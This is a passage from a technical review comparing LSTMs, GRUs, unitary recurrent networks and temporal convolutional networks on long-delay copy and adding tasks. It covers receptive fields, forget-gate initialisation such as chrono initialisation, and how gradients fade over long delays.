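These results do not transfer directly to the TCN, because dilation changes the shape of the curve. When Luo and colleagues replaced three of fifteen layers with layers of dilation 2, 4 and 8, the influential region became much larger and roughly rectangular. In a TCN with filters of size 2 and one convolution per level, each input within reach has exactly one route to the output, so the curve is flat. With two convolutions per level, it becomes a triangle. Larger filters round it off further, but the largest dilations still account for most of the spread. In the published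 network for $T = 1000$, the routes through the convolutions centre on inputs 1,785 steps back, with a standard deviation of about 480. The task requires a reach of 1,010 steps, which lies well inside the curve.

If an input's influence depended only on the number of routes from it to the output, recent inputs would have very little weight in a TCN, because they lie at the near edge of the window. The shortcuts counteract this by carrying values upward without moving them in time, so the more blocks a signal skips, the closer it stays to the present. Luo and colleagues found that shortcuts shrink the influential region in image networks. In a causal network, they should pull it towards the most recent steps, especially early in training, when the filters' weights are small.

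However, this describes how a network starts and what it tends towards, and training can change it. For the copy task, the ideal network gives all its weight to one distance, which looks nothing like a bell curve. Luo's team tried to help training by starting with larger weights at the edges of the filters. This made training on images 30% faster in a few cases, but not consistently.

On real data, a longer window helps some networks more than others. In *Receptive Field Analysis of Temporal Convolutional Networks for Monaural Speech Dereverberation*, Ravenscroft, Goetze and Hain (2022) trained TCNs to remove echo from recorded speech. A longer window significantly improved the smaller networks. It also helped more in rooms where the echo took longer to die away, as one would expect if the network used the additional inputs.

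Designers of newer networks have tried to enlarge the part of the window that influences the output. ModernTCN, a 2024 convolutional network for time series, does this with much larger filters. Akacik and Hoogendoorn re-examined it in *ModernTCN Revisited* and found that its influential region was still smaller than that of global convolutional models such as Hyena, whose filters can be as long as the sequence.

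### What the fixed window costs

Storing the whole window at run time takes more memory than storing a recurrent network's state. For the copy task at $T = 1000$, the LSTM in Bai's comparison stores 100 numbers, a cell value and an output for each of its 50 units, while the TCN stores the last 3,571 characters. With only ten possible characters, this takes less than two kilobytes, but audio or sensor data with many values per step needs much more memory.

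A program that stores only the raw inputs must also recompute the layers above them at every step. It can avoid this by keeping each layer's recent outputs as well. Each convolution then needs its last $(k-1)d$ input values in each channel, about 35,700 numbers in total for this network.

TCNs have the advantage during training. A TCN can process all the time steps in a sequence at once, whereas a recurrent network has to compute each state before the next. Bai and colleagues also found that LSTMs and GRUs tended to use several times as much memory as TCNs in training, because they store the intermediate results of all their gates.

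The window also has a hard limit, so an input even one step beyond it cannot affect the output. The network for $T = 1000$ could not copy at a delay of 3,561 steps however long it trained, because the symbols would be 3,571 steps back and its window ends at 3,570. To extend the window, the designer has to add a block, enlarge the filters or increase the dilation, and then train again.

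## Recurrent and convolutional networks of equal size as the delay grows

Bai and colleagues compared their TCN with an LSTM, a GRU and a plain recurrent network on artificial memory tests, on images read one pixel at a time, and on music and text. In the copy task, only the TCN recalled the symbols at long delays. Other teams have also found that LSTMs lose the symbols, but the delay at which this happens ranges from under 50 steps to more than 200, depending on the network's size and training.

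### Matching the networks

For each task, Bai's team gave all four networks about the same number of weights, roughly 16,000 for copying at $T = 1000$ and 70,000 for the adding problem and the pixel images. They mostly trained the TCN with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.002.

They tuned the recurrent networks by grid search, training with many combinations of settings and keeping the best. The search covered the optimiser, the learning rate, the threshold for scaling down large gradients, the amount of recurrent dropout (randomly blanking parts of the state during training) and the initial bias of the forget gate. The paper's supplement lists the settings chosen for the LSTM on each task. New architectures often beat old ones partly because their designers tune them more thoroughly, so the search was a reasonable precaution.

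### Copying, adding and reading pixels

The table gives results on the memory tests and, for comparison, the score of a network that remembers nothing useful. Lower scores are better for copying and adding, and higher scores are better for the two image tasks.

| Task | Weights | No memory | LSTM | GRU | Plain RNN | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, $T = 1000$ (loss) | 16,000 | 0.0204 | 0.0204 | 0.0197 | 0.0202 | 0.000035 |
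| Adding, 600 steps (squared error) | 70,000 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.000053 | 0.177 | 0.000058 |
| Digits, pixels in order (accuracy) | 70,000 | about 10% | 87.2% | 96.2% | 21.5% | 99.0% |
| Digits, pixels scrambled (accuracy) | 70,000 | about 10% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 25.3% | 97.2% |

On the copy task, the plain recurrent network recovered only about a quarter of a bit out of 30, between the LSTM and the GRU. The TCN's loss summed over all 1,020 steps is 0.036, equivalent to giving the correct string of ten symbols a probability of about 96%.

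The adding problem gave a different ranking. The GRU did as well as the TCN but took longer to get there, while the LSTM did hardly better than always answering 1. The GRU's typical error was about 0.007 on a sum that averages 1, which limits how quickly it can have been forgetting. If a stored number shrank by a fixed fraction at every step, numbers that arrived early would shrink more than later ones, and the network could not correct for this without also keeping track of when each one arrived. Under that assumption, the GRU could have lost at most about one ten-thousandth of the stored value per step, which is a half-life of roughly 7,000 steps.

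So training can produce a GRU that holds a number for hundreds of steps, and the failure on copying cannot come from a general inability to do this. However, the two GRUs differed in size, and adding requires much less exact storage than copying.

In the image tasks, a network reads the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one by one and then identifies the digit. With the pixels in their natural order, the GRU's accuracy was within three percentage points of the TCN's. When Bai's team scrambled the pixels, using the same new order for every image, the TCN led by about ten points. Scrambling scatters neighbouring pixels across the sequence, so a network has to combine information over longer distances.

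Bai's LSTM scored surprisingly low on the ordered pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier reached 98.2% with a 128-unit LSTM, which has almost the same number of weights. Their LSTM also did well on the adding problem up to 400 steps and still beat the baseline at 750, whereas Bai's barely beat it at 600. Despite the grid search, Bai's LSTM evidently performed worse than an LSTM of that size can.

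The TCN's lead holds up better on the scrambled pixels. Arjovsky's LSTM scored 88%. In *Analyzing and Exploiting NARX Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, DiPietro, Rupprecht and colleagues (2017) got 89.6% with 100 units and 92.4% with 512, well short of the TCN's 97.2%.

DiPietro's team also tested how much of the sequence their largest LSTM was using by repeating the experiment with only the last 200 of the 784 scrambled pixels. The error rate was 7.4%, against 7.6% with the full sequence, so the LSTM had gained nothing from the first 584 pixels. The team also tested a recurrent network of their own design, which has direct connections to states up to 128 steps back. Its error rate rose from 4.5% to 6.0% without the early pixels, so they did contain useful information.

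### Accuracy at increasing delays

Bai and colleagues then tested how recall changes with the delay, using a TCN, an LSTM and a GRU with about 10,000 weights each. They measured accuracy on the last ten symbols, where guessing gives 12.5%. The TCN reached 100% at every delay, while the LSTM fell below 20% before $T = 50$ and the GRU before $T = 200$. The delays went up to about 250, the last TCN point in the survey *Recent Trends in Modelling the Continuous Time Series using Deep Learning* (2024), which reproduces these results. The TCN's 100% accuracy therefore covers a fairly short range, and the evidence for longer delays comes from the loss at $T = 1000$.

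In *Convolutional Sequence Modeling Revisited*, the May 2018 workshop version of their paper, Bai, Kolter and Koltun conclude from these results that the "infinite memory" advantage of recurrent networks is "largely absent in practice". The longer paper adds that TCNs have a longer memory than recurrent networks of the same capacity. By capacity they mean the number of weights, not the amount of information a state can hold.

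### Where LSTMs failed in other studies

The LSTM's weakness at long delays was already known in 2018. Arjovsky and colleagues had trained an LSTM with 40 units and about 6,500 weights at delays of 100, 200, 300 and 500 steps, and it beat the memoryless baseline only at 100. They tried a few optimisers and kept the one that converged fastest.

In *Full-Capacity Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wisdom, Powers and colleagues (2016) tested a larger LSTM, with 68 units and about 22,000 weights, at longer delays of 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The LSTM never did better than the baseline, while a norm-preserving recurrent network with the same number of weights solved the task at both delays. This is evidence against attributing the LSTM's failure to its size or to recurrence itself.

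DiPietro and colleagues tested an LSTM of 100 units with the same layout. It solved the task at a delay of 50 steps but failed as they raised the delay to 400. They lengthened the string in proportion to the delay, from five symbols to forty, each drawn from ten possibilities, so the network had to store about 17 bits at the shortest delay and 133 at the longest. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a longer delay from that of a longer string.

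Nair and Indiveri (2019), in *Mapping high-performance RNNs to in-memory neuromorphic chips*, got much better results by training a 128-unit LSTM on short delays first and then on gradually longer ones.

| Study | LSTM | Symbols to copy | Delays | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, accuracy test | about 10,000 weights | 10 | up to about 250 | under 20% accuracy before 50 |
| Bai and colleagues, loss test | 50 units | 10 | 1,000 | at the baseline |
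| Arjovsky and colleagues | 40 units | 10 | 100 to 500 | beats the baseline only at 100 |
| Wisdom and colleagues | 68 units | 10 | 1,000 and 2,000 | at the baseline |
| DiPietro and colleagues | 100 units | 5 to 40 | 50 to 400 | solves 50, fails as the delay rises |
| Nair and Indiveri | 128 units, delays lengthened in stages | varied | up to 200 | over 99.5% of all output steps correct |

Arjovsky's 40-unit LSTM beat the baseline at 100 steps, while Bai's somewhat larger one was near chance before 50. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Arjovsky measured loss and Bai measured accuracy. A network that recalls less than one symbol in ten has a loss below the baseline and an accuracy below 20%. DiPietro's success at 50 steps is harder to reconcile with Bai's result, though DiPietro's LSTM had about twice as many units and half as much to remember, and the plot shows only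 the best five of fifty training runs.

In these studies, every LSTM trained from scratch at a fixed delay of 500 steps or more stayed at the baseline.

### Training on gradually longer delays

Nair and Indiveri used a harder version of the copy task in which the length of the string varies, so the network cannot rely on a fixed number of symbols. They used curriculum learning, starting with a delay of three steps and lengthening it whenever accuracy passed 99%. The LSTM ended with more than 99.5% accuracy at every delay they tested, up to 200 steps. They contrast this with the results of Arjovsky's and Bai's teams.

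Their accuracy includes the blank steps. A plain network that output only blanks scored 84% at a delay of 30, and this strategy would score over 95% with ten symbols and a delay of 200. At that delay, a score of 99.5% allows about one wrong symbol in ten. That is still far better than Bai's LSTM, which was close to chance at a quarter of the delay.

Training was unstable beyond 30 steps, even when it eventually succeeded, and it needed smaller learning rates and scaled-down gradients. Nair and Indiveri removed the instability by smoothing the LSTM's output, making each output a weighted average of the previous output and the new one. This version reached more than 99.5% accuracy at delays of up to 500 steps. At that length, a network could get two or three of the ten symbols wrong and still score about 99.5%.

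Their LSTM had about 70,000 weights, roughly seven times as many as the networks in Bai's accuracy test, so its size may explain part of the improvement. Their results on the adding problem suggest that size matters less than the training method. An LSTM with two units and about forty weights learned to add when they lengthened the sequences in stages. Its squared error stayed below 0.001 on sequences of up to 100,000 steps, while Bai's LSTM, with 70,000 weights, failed at 600. The small network also handled sequences with more than ten marked numbers after training on at most ten, which indicates it had learned a general rule for keeping a running total.

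*Explain My Surprise* (2022) trains a memory to predict the future outcomes about which the model is most uncertain, using only short stretches of backpropagation. The comparison included LSTMs at delays of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 steps. At the longest delays, the new method did better than LSTMs trained with backpropagation through the whole sequence, while storing 10 to 250 times fewer intermediate results.

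### Repeating the comparison

In *CKConv*, Romero, Kuzina and colleagues (2021) ran a comparison close to Bai's. They tested a GRU and a TCN, each with 16,000 weights, on copying at lengths from 100 to 6,000 steps, and counted only 100% accuracy as success. The GRU failed at every length. The TCN succeeded at 100, 200 and 1,000 steps but failed at 3,000 and 6,000. Those failures were inevitable, because a TCN with seven blocks and filters of size 7 has a window of 1,525 steps. They therefore reproduced Bai's copying result, along with the TCN's main limitation.

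Romero's team also ran the adding problem with 70,000 weights per network. The GRU solved it at 200 steps and failed at 1,000. This is compatible with the GRU's success at 600 steps in Bai's study, because the team tested no lengths between 200 and 1,000. In *IGLOO* (2018), a larger GRU with 155,000 weights learned the task at 1,000 steps.

*IGLOO* also reports how long each network took to train:

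| Adding problem | GRU | LSTM | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 153 seconds | over 1,500 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 1,000 steps | 1,298 seconds | over 2,000 seconds | 171 seconds |

The networks within each row had similar numbers of weights. The TCN's advantage over the GRU grew from a factor of two to nearly eight as the sequences got longer. The LSTM ran out of time before reaching the target in both cases, which fits Bai's finding that GRUs learn this task much more easily than LSTMs. On copying, the recurrent networks converged slowly even at short delays, while the TCN converged quickly but sometimes got stuck above 1,000 steps.

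### What equal weight counts equalise

A recurrent network and a TCN with the same number of weights do roughly the same amount of arithmetic per time step, provided the TCN stores its earlier results. Each network then applies every weight once per step, so 16,000 weights require about 16,000 multiplications.

Networks with the same number of weights can have states of different sizes. With ten possible input characters, 16,000 weights are enough for about 116 plain units, 66 GRU units or 57 LSTM units. This probably made little difference on the copy task, which requires holding only 30 bits. The gap between the TCN's stored window and the LSTM's state is much larger and is part of what the experiment set out to compare, so "equal size" refers only to the number of learned weights.

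Ziv found that recurrent networks copy better when the same resources are spread over several stacked layers. Bai's LSTM for $T = 1000$ had all 50 of its units in a single layer, so a deeper recurrent network of equal size might have done better.

Bai's team fitted the TCN's window to the known delay. An LSTM has no such window, but its initial forget-gate bias has a similar role because it sets how quickly the cell forgets at the start of training. The grid search included different values of this bias. Deriving the value from the known delay would have been closer to choosing the window, and it improves LSTMs considerably.

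Even the weight counts are not entirely consistent. The main results give about 16,000 weights for copying at $T = 1000$, but an LSTM with the published 50 units has only 11,000 to 13,000, depending on whether it reads each character as a single number or as one of ten categories. The published TCN has 12,000 to 13,000, so the two networks are fairly close in size but both smaller than stated. The accuracy test used still smaller networks, with about 10,000 weights. These discrepancies make the experiment harder to reproduce exactly, but they could not plausibly explain the gap between the LSTM's loss of 0.0204 and the TCN's 0.000035.

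A more serious gap is that Bai and colleagues report a single number for each network on each task, without showing how much the result varies between training runs. Results for recurrent networks vary a lot. DiPietro's team ran fifty trials per configuration with random learning rates and starting weights, and reported only the best tenth because most trials went badly for every type of network they tested. With this much variation, one failed run is weak evidence of what a network can learn, and a small difference such as that between the GRU's 0.0197 and the LSTM's 0.0204 could easily be due to chance. The TCN's result may also depend on the run, since *IGLOO* found that it sometimes got stuck at long delays.

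## Why LSTMs and GRUs lose the symbols: forget gates, gradients and initial settings

In the 2018 comparison, LSTMs and GRUs failed to reproduce ten symbols that a convolutional network of the same size reproduced. Much of the cause is their initial settings. A newly initialised LSTM loses a stored number within a few steps, and the error signal that could teach it to keep the number fades just as fast. LSTMs initialised to forget more slowly do better than the memoryless baseline, even at a delay of 2,000 steps.

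### The state has room for the symbols

An LSTM with 50 cells could hold the copy task's 30 bits in the signs of 30 cells. Collins and colleagues found that a unit can hold far more than one bit, so the state has more capacity than the task needs.

Collins's team also measured how much information about a task a network's weights can store. They trained networks to give random yes-or-no labels to random inputs, then calculated how much information about the labels the answers contained. Every type of network stored between 3 and 6 bits per weight, about 5 on average. At that rate, 12,000 weights could hold about 60,000 bits, while copying needs only one simple rule. Plain networks stored slightly more per weight than gated ones, but with 1,000 random training settings on the parentheses-counting task, training diverged in 21.5% of runs for a single-layer plain network and 12% for an LSTM.

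Stacking several recurrent layers increases capacity. Ziv proved that, in a simplified type of recurrent network that multiplies the state by the input, two layers can represent far more complicated relationships between the beginning and end of a sequence than one layer can. His experiments on more common networks agree with the proof. Some of his small single-layer networks could not reproduce 150 bits at any delay above zero, while deeper networks with the same number of weights could. When comparing the start of a sequence with its end, a three-layer network handled 1,350 characters and a single-layer network only 270.

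Depth may therefore matter for longer strings. But the standard copy task has only a fifth as much content as Ziv's, and Wisdom's norm-preserving network solved it with no more weights than the LSTM that failed, so a lack of capacity does not explain the LSTM's failure.

### How fast a stored value fades

During the delay, the input is the same blank character at every step. Suppose that the input gate lets almost nothing in and the recurrent weights add almost nothing. The LSTM's cell update then reduces to a multiplication by the forget gate, and after $n$ steps with a constant gate

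$$c_{t+n} \approx f^{\,n} c_t, \qquad f = \sigma(b_f)$$

where $b_f$ is the bias of the forget gate. Practitioners commonly start this bias at 1, which gives $f = 0.731$. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Forget Gate*, worked out what this means for images of handwritten digits read pixel by pixel, where runs of 10 to 20 empty pixels are common. After only ten of them, at most 4.4% of the stored value is left. After 50 steps the remainder is $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$, small enough for ordinary single-precision arithmetic to lose most of it when adding it to a number near 1.

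To keep about 37% ($1/e$) of its value over $\tau$ steps, a cell needs a gate value of about $1 - 1/\tau$. The corresponding bias is $\ln(\tau - 1)$, or about 6.9 for 1,000 steps.

| Forget-gate bias | Gate value | Left after 50 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ | about $10^{-301}$ |
| 1 | 0.731 | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | about $10^{-136}$ |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.0018 | about $10^{-55}$ |
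| 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.61 | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

The same arithmetic applies to a GRU, with $1 - z_t$ in place of the forget gate. If its update gate starts with a bias of 0, a GRU keeps half of its old state at each step. For a delay of 1,000 steps, even a value of 0.99 for the forget gate or $1 - z_t$ is too low, so training has to bring it very close to 1.

### The learning signal fades at the same rate

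Training could in principle raise the gates. The derivative of a later cell value with respect to an earlier one, taken along the cell itself, is the product of the forget gates in between:

$$\frac{\partial c_{t+n}}{\partial c_t} = \prod_{k=t+1}^{t+n} f_k$$

The gate values that shrink a stored symbol during the delay shrink the error gradient by the same factors as it travels back from the answer to the step where the symbol arrived. With a gate value of 0.731 and a delay of 50 steps, less than a millionth of the gradient remains. Over short distances the gradient stays at a normal size, so the network soon learns to output blanks and recognise when the answer is due. This brings it to the memoryless baseline, but the gradient that would teach it to store symbols is negligible by comparison.

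The cell also affects later cells indirectly, through the output $h_t$, which feeds into the gates and the candidate content. Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026), in *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculated the combined effect for untrained networks with no input and a state close to zero. They express the size of the random recurrent weights as a gain $g$, the standard deviation of a weight times the square root of the number of units. Below a critical gain $g_c$, any activity in the network dies away. Above it, activity sustains itself and becomes chaotic. For an LSTM with $N$ cells,

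$$g_c = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left( \frac{i_j\, o_j}{1 - f_j} \right)^2 \right)^{-1/2}$$

where $i_j$, $o_j$ and $f_j$ are the starting values of cell $j$'s input, output and forget gates. With all biases at zero, every gate is 0.5 and the critical gain is 2. The team's simulations of LSTMs and GRUs agree with this value.

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby describe starting weights with a gain of 1 as standard. With a forget-gate bias of 1 and the other biases at 0, the formula gives a critical gain of 1.08, so these common settings start an LSTM just below the threshold. In a large network, the slowest-fading pattern of activity then keeps about 98% of its size per step, compared with 73% for a single cell by itself. That pattern keeps 38% of its size after 50 steps, but few patterns fade this slowly, and the network needs several to hold ten symbols. After 1,000 steps, even the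 slowest has shrunk to $5 \times 10^{-9}$ of its original size. The gate arithmetic therefore overstates the loss over short delays but correctly predicts that almost nothing survives long ones.

The copy task also doesn't reward partial progress. At a fixed delay of 500 steps, a network that learns to hold the symbols for 60 steps instead of 50 has the same loss, so it has no incentive to open its gates a little further. Training on gradually longer delays, as Nair and Indiveri did, rewards these small improvements. The adding problem rewards them too, because the second marked number sometimes arrives only a few steps before the answer. This may partly explain why the GRU in the 2018 comparison could learn to add over 600 steps but not to copy over 1,000.

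### How many sequences a faint signal requires

A very small gradient could still teach the network something if it pointed consistently in the right direction over many training sequences. Livi (2026), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculated how many sequences this would take. He treats learning across a delay of $\ell$ steps as a detection problem, in which the part of the gradient that comes from $\ell$ steps back has to stand out from random variation between sequences. If $s(\ell)$ is the strength of this signal, the number of sequences needed grows as

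$$N(\ell) \propto s(\ell)^{-\kappa}$$

The exponent $\kappa$ is 2 if the random variation follows a normal distribution, and larger if extreme values are more common. The learnability window is the longest delay at which the signal is detectable with a given number of sequences.

If the signal shrinks by a constant factor at each step, the number of sequences needed grows exponentially with the delay. With a factor of 0.731 and $\kappa = 2$, each extra step of delay multiplies that number by 1.87, and ten extra steps multiply it by more than 500, so doubling the data extends the window by only about one step. If the signal instead fades as a power of the delay, the window grows as a power of the number of sequences, so more data helps much more. This slower fading can arise when cells forget at very different rates, because the slowest cells still carry a signal after the others have lost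 theirs.

Livi trained five kinds of recurrent network with 256 units each. Their target at every step was a weighted sum of inputs from 64, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 steps earlier, plus noise. He then measured the learning signal in the trained networks at lags of up to 768 steps:

| Network | How the signal fades | Learnability window with 25,600 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| One constant gate | exponentially, about 5% per step | 316 steps |
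| One gate shared by all units | exponentially, about 7% per step | 162 steps |
| A separate gate for each unit | roughly as a power of the lag | 687 steps |
| GRU | roughly as a power of the lag | 763 steps |
| LSTM | between the two patterns | 768 steps (the longest tested) |

The LSTM's forget gates started near 0.5. After training, most of its cells had a time scale of about two steps, but a few had much longer ones, so a poor start does not always prevent an LSTM from developing a long memory. Unlike the copy task, Livi's task rewards progress at several distances. Detecting a signal is necessary for learning but not sufficient, and Livi does not claim that the networks predicted the target particularly well.

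### From changes of speed to gates

A cell's forgetting time can also be set in advance. In *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Warp Time?*, Tallec and Ollivier (2018) derived a rule for this from an argument about why gates are useful. They pointed out that inserting a fixed number of blanks between the inputs can make a task impossible for a plain recurrent network to learn, so they asked what kind of network could handle the slowed-down data as easily as the original.

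They begin by writing the plain network as a process in continuous time:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \tanh(Wx + Uh + b) - h$$

If the input runs at a fraction $\alpha$ of its original speed, the network must slow down by the same factor, which multiplies the whole right-hand side by $\alpha$. In discrete steps the update becomes

$$h_{t+1} = \alpha \tanh(W x_t + U h_t + b) + (1-\alpha)\, h_t$$

A leaky network keeps a share $1-\alpha$ of its old state at every step. With no further input, its state fades as $e^{-\alpha t}$, so its forgetting time is about $1/\alpha$ steps.

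Real data may speed up and slow down unpredictably. The constant $\alpha$ must then become a quantity $g_t$ that the network computes from its inputs, and each unit can have its own. The update becomes

$$h_{t+1} = g_t \odot \tanh(W x_t + U h_t + b) + (1 - g_t) \odot h_t$$

This is a GRU without the reset gate, and it closely resembles an LSTM cell with input gate $g_t$ and forget gate $1 - g_t$. A unit with gate value $g_t$ remembers for about $1/g_t$ steps. Since $g_t$ cannot exceed 1, the argument applies to data that is stretched out in time, such as symbols separated by blanks, but not to data that changes too fast for the network.

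Tallec and Ollivier tested this on random sequences in which each character appeared several times in a row, and the network had to output the previous character. When every character had the same number of repeats, leaky and gated networks both solved the task. When the number varied, only the gated networks solved it perfectly.

Gate values also set the time scale of a trained network. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (Hirschi, 2026) adapts an LSTM that predicts the moisture of wildfire fuels with a 10-hour response time to fuels with response times of 1, 100 and 1,000 hours. The adaptation changes only a small fraction of the number of parameters that standard retraining methods change, and the predictions are about as accurate.

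### Chrono initialisation

If the dependencies in the data span up to $T_{\max}$ steps, the cells should start with forgetting times in that range. Tallec and Ollivier therefore draw the initial biases of an LSTM's forget and input gates as follows, a scheme they call chrono initialisation:

$$b_f \sim \ln\big(\mathcal{U}[1,\, T_{\max} - 1]\big), \qquad b_i = -b_f$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution. If the draw is $u$, the cell's forget gate starts at $u/(u+1)$, which gives a forgetting time of $u + 1$ steps. Training can change the biases afterwards.

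The initial setting of the input gate matters too. If a cell has a forget gate of 0.999 and an input gate of 0.5, then during a long run of blanks it adds half of the candidate value at each step until the total reaches about 500 times the candidate. The tanh that follows the cell is then flat, so the gradient vanishes there. Setting $b_i = -b_f$ makes the two gates add up to 1, which keeps the cell from growing larger than its candidate values. The drawback is that a cell with a forgetting time of 750 steps lets in only 1/750 of each new symbol until training opens the input gate for symbols. This is a much smaller obstacle than a forget gate of 0.731, which leaves only about $10^{-68}$ of the stored value after 500 steps.

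Tallec and Ollivier trained LSTMs with 128 units and compared chrono initialisation with the usual forget-gate bias of 1:

| Task | $T_{\max}$ | Result with chrono initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, fixed delay of 500 | 750 | far better than the usual bias |
| Copying, fixed delay of 2,000 | 3,000 | far better than the usual bias |
| Copying, random delay of up to 500 | 500 | no difference, both did well |
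| Copying, random delay of up to 1,000 | 1,000 | far better than the usual bias |
| Adding, 200 steps | 200 | significantly faster learning |
| Adding, 750 steps | 750 | learned seven times faster |

In the fixed-delay copy tasks, the LSTMs with chrono initialisation did not get stuck at the memoryless baseline. About a third of their cells started with a forgetting time longer than the delay. The 2018 failures at long delays therefore reflect how training started, and do not show that an LSTM cannot hold the symbols.

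The random-delay results also support the partial-credit explanation. When delays vary between 1 and 500 steps, about a tenth of the training sequences have a delay of 50 steps or less, and an LSTM with the usual bias can learn from these before the longer ones. When the range extends to 1,000 steps, only a twentieth of the sequences are that short, and an LSTM with the usual bias falls behind.

Network size may account for part of the success. A 128-unit LSTM has about 70,000 weights, several times as many as the LSTM that failed at 1,000 steps in the 2018 comparison. Tallec and Ollivier's LSTMs with the usual bias also did better than the 40-unit LSTM of Arjovsky's team, and Tallec and Ollivier attribute this to size, longer training and the bias of 1. Their chrono and usual-bias LSTMs both had 128 units, so the difference between those two must come from the initial biases. It is less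 clear whether a 50-unit LSTM with chrono initialisation would also beat the baseline at 1,000 steps.

Chrono initialisation made much less difference on other data. With 512 units, it raised accuracy on scrambled digit pixels from 95.4% to 96.3% and made no clear difference with the pixels in order. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby used it in a simplified LSTM with only a forget gate, which reached 92.5% on scrambled pixels, against 91% for their standard LSTM. They found that such a network needed this initialisation to work on a wide range of data.

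In Fioratti's formula, the critical gain does not depend on $T_{\max}$, because each cell's input gate equals one minus its forget gate and the two cancel. With an output-gate bias of 0, the critical gain is 2. A designer can therefore lengthen the forgetting times without rescaling the weights. Fioratti and colleagues tested their criterion on networks whose recurrent weights stayed at their random starting values, so it is still unclear how well it predicts what training can achieve.

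### Recall without training the recurrent weights

If the starting values matter this much, a network might be able to remember even when its recurrent weights are never trained. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tested this with a one-bit memory task. An agent receives a bit, then a run of zeros, and has to report the bit at the end. In one version of each network, the recurrent weights stayed frozen at random starting values and training changed only the layers that read the state.

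The frozen and trained GRUs both recalled the bit perfectly at delays of up to 128 steps, so training the recurrent weights for 10 million steps of interaction with the task did not extend the range of perfect recall. The trained GRU's success at 128 steps may therefore owe more to its initial weights than to anything it learned about memory. Training did help a linear recurrent unit, a simpler network with a linear state update. Its range was 512 steps when trained and 256 when frozen.

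This is a much easier test than copying ten symbols, because the network only has to preserve a trace of one bit, and the zeros that follow do little to disturb it. The network also learns from rewards by trial and error, which gives a noisier learning signal than the correct answers used in the copy task. Still, this is another case in which training did not lengthen a GRU's memory.

### Who supplies the delay

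Chrono initialisation uses information that the usual starting values do not contain. For the copy task, Tallec and Ollivier set $T_{\max}$ to one and a half times the delay, so the LSTM's starting values already reflect roughly how long it must remember. This is arguably not a fair test of whether the network can discover long dependencies by itself.

The same objection applies to the TCN, whose designers fitted its window to the delay. The usual bias of 1 also amounts to a guess about the delay, because it gives a forget gate of 0.731, which corresponds to a forgetting time of about four steps. A fairer comparison than the one in 2018 would set a TCN against a chrono-initialised LSTM of equal size.

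Training cannot lengthen a TCN's window, but it can raise an LSTM's forget gates if $T_{\max}$ was set too small. This is unlikely at long delays because the gradient fades.

For data whose time scale is completely unknown, Tallec and Ollivier suggest drawing each cell's forgetting time from a distribution with a very long tail, in which the probability of $k$ steps is proportional to $1/(k \ln^2(k+1))$. Most cells would then have a short memory and a few a very long one. In a 128-unit LSTM, only about six cells would start with a forgetting time above 500 steps. To store the string, those six would have to hold five bits each, unless training lengthened the memory of other cells.

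Text has no single delay that could be used to set $T_{\max}$. Tallec and Ollivier set it to 8 for predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, and the LSTM's loss fell from 1.38 to 1.37 bits per character. They suspect that short-range dependencies dominate this task, in which case a longer memory would help little.

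## Recurrent networks that solve the copy task, and what a fixed delay allows

Some recurrent networks without gates can reproduce the ten symbols after long delays. Their state-to-state matrix preserves the norm of the state, so the symbols do not fade, however long the delay. These networks solve the standard copy task much faster than LSTMs and GRUs. However, a network can solve that task by counting the steps of one known delay, and when the delay varies, norm-preserving networks fail while gated networks still succeed.

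### Matrices that preserve length

An orthogonal matrix is a real matrix $W$ with $W^\top W = I$. It can rotate or reflect a vector but cannot change its length, so $\|Wh\| = \|h\|$. A unitary matrix does the same for vectors of complex numbers. A vector multiplied a thousand times by an orthogonal matrix keeps its full length, though usually not its direction, whereas repeated multiplication by a forget gate below 1 shrinks it.

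The gradient travels back through the same matrix, so only the activation function can change its length. For an error $E$ at the last step $n$, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that

$$\left\| \frac{\partial E}{\partial h_t} \right\| \le \left\| \frac{\partial E}{\partial h_n} \right\| \prod_{k=t+1}^{n} \|D_k\|$$

Here $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of each unit's activation function at step $k$, and $\|D_k\|$ is the largest of these slopes in absolute value. A tanh has a slope below 1 almost everywhere, so the product can still shrink quickly. With a ReLU, the largest slope is exactly 1 as long as at least one unit is active. The gradient then cannot grow as it propagates back through time, so training does not need to scale it down.

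The bound is only an upper limit, so gradients can still vanish. Arjovsky's team measured the gradient while training on the adding problem. At the start of training it had the same size at every step of their network, but after 100 iterations it shrank with distance back in time in every network they tested, though least in theirs.

An ordinary gradient step would make a unitary matrix non-unitary. The team avoided this by building the matrix as a product of simple matrices that are unitary whatever their parameters: rotations of single units, reflections, a fixed shuffle and Fourier transforms. The product has only seven parameters per unit. Their activation function, modReLU, changes the size of a complex number by a learned amount but keeps its angle, because they suspected that angles matter for long storage. The learned amount starts at zero, so the untrained network is linear.

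With 128 units and about 6,500 weights, this network solved the copy task at delays of 100, 200, 300 and 500 steps in relatively few iterations. It never settled at the memoryless baseline, whereas the LSTM of equal size did at the longer delays.

### Delays of 1,000 steps and more

Wisdom and colleagues pointed out that Arjovsky's construction leaves out most unitary matrices. The construction has $7N$ parameters for $N$ units, but specifying an arbitrary unitary matrix takes $N^2$ real numbers, which is more than $7N$ for any network with more than seven units. They therefore trained the whole matrix, multiplying it at each training step by another unitary matrix so that it stayed unitary.

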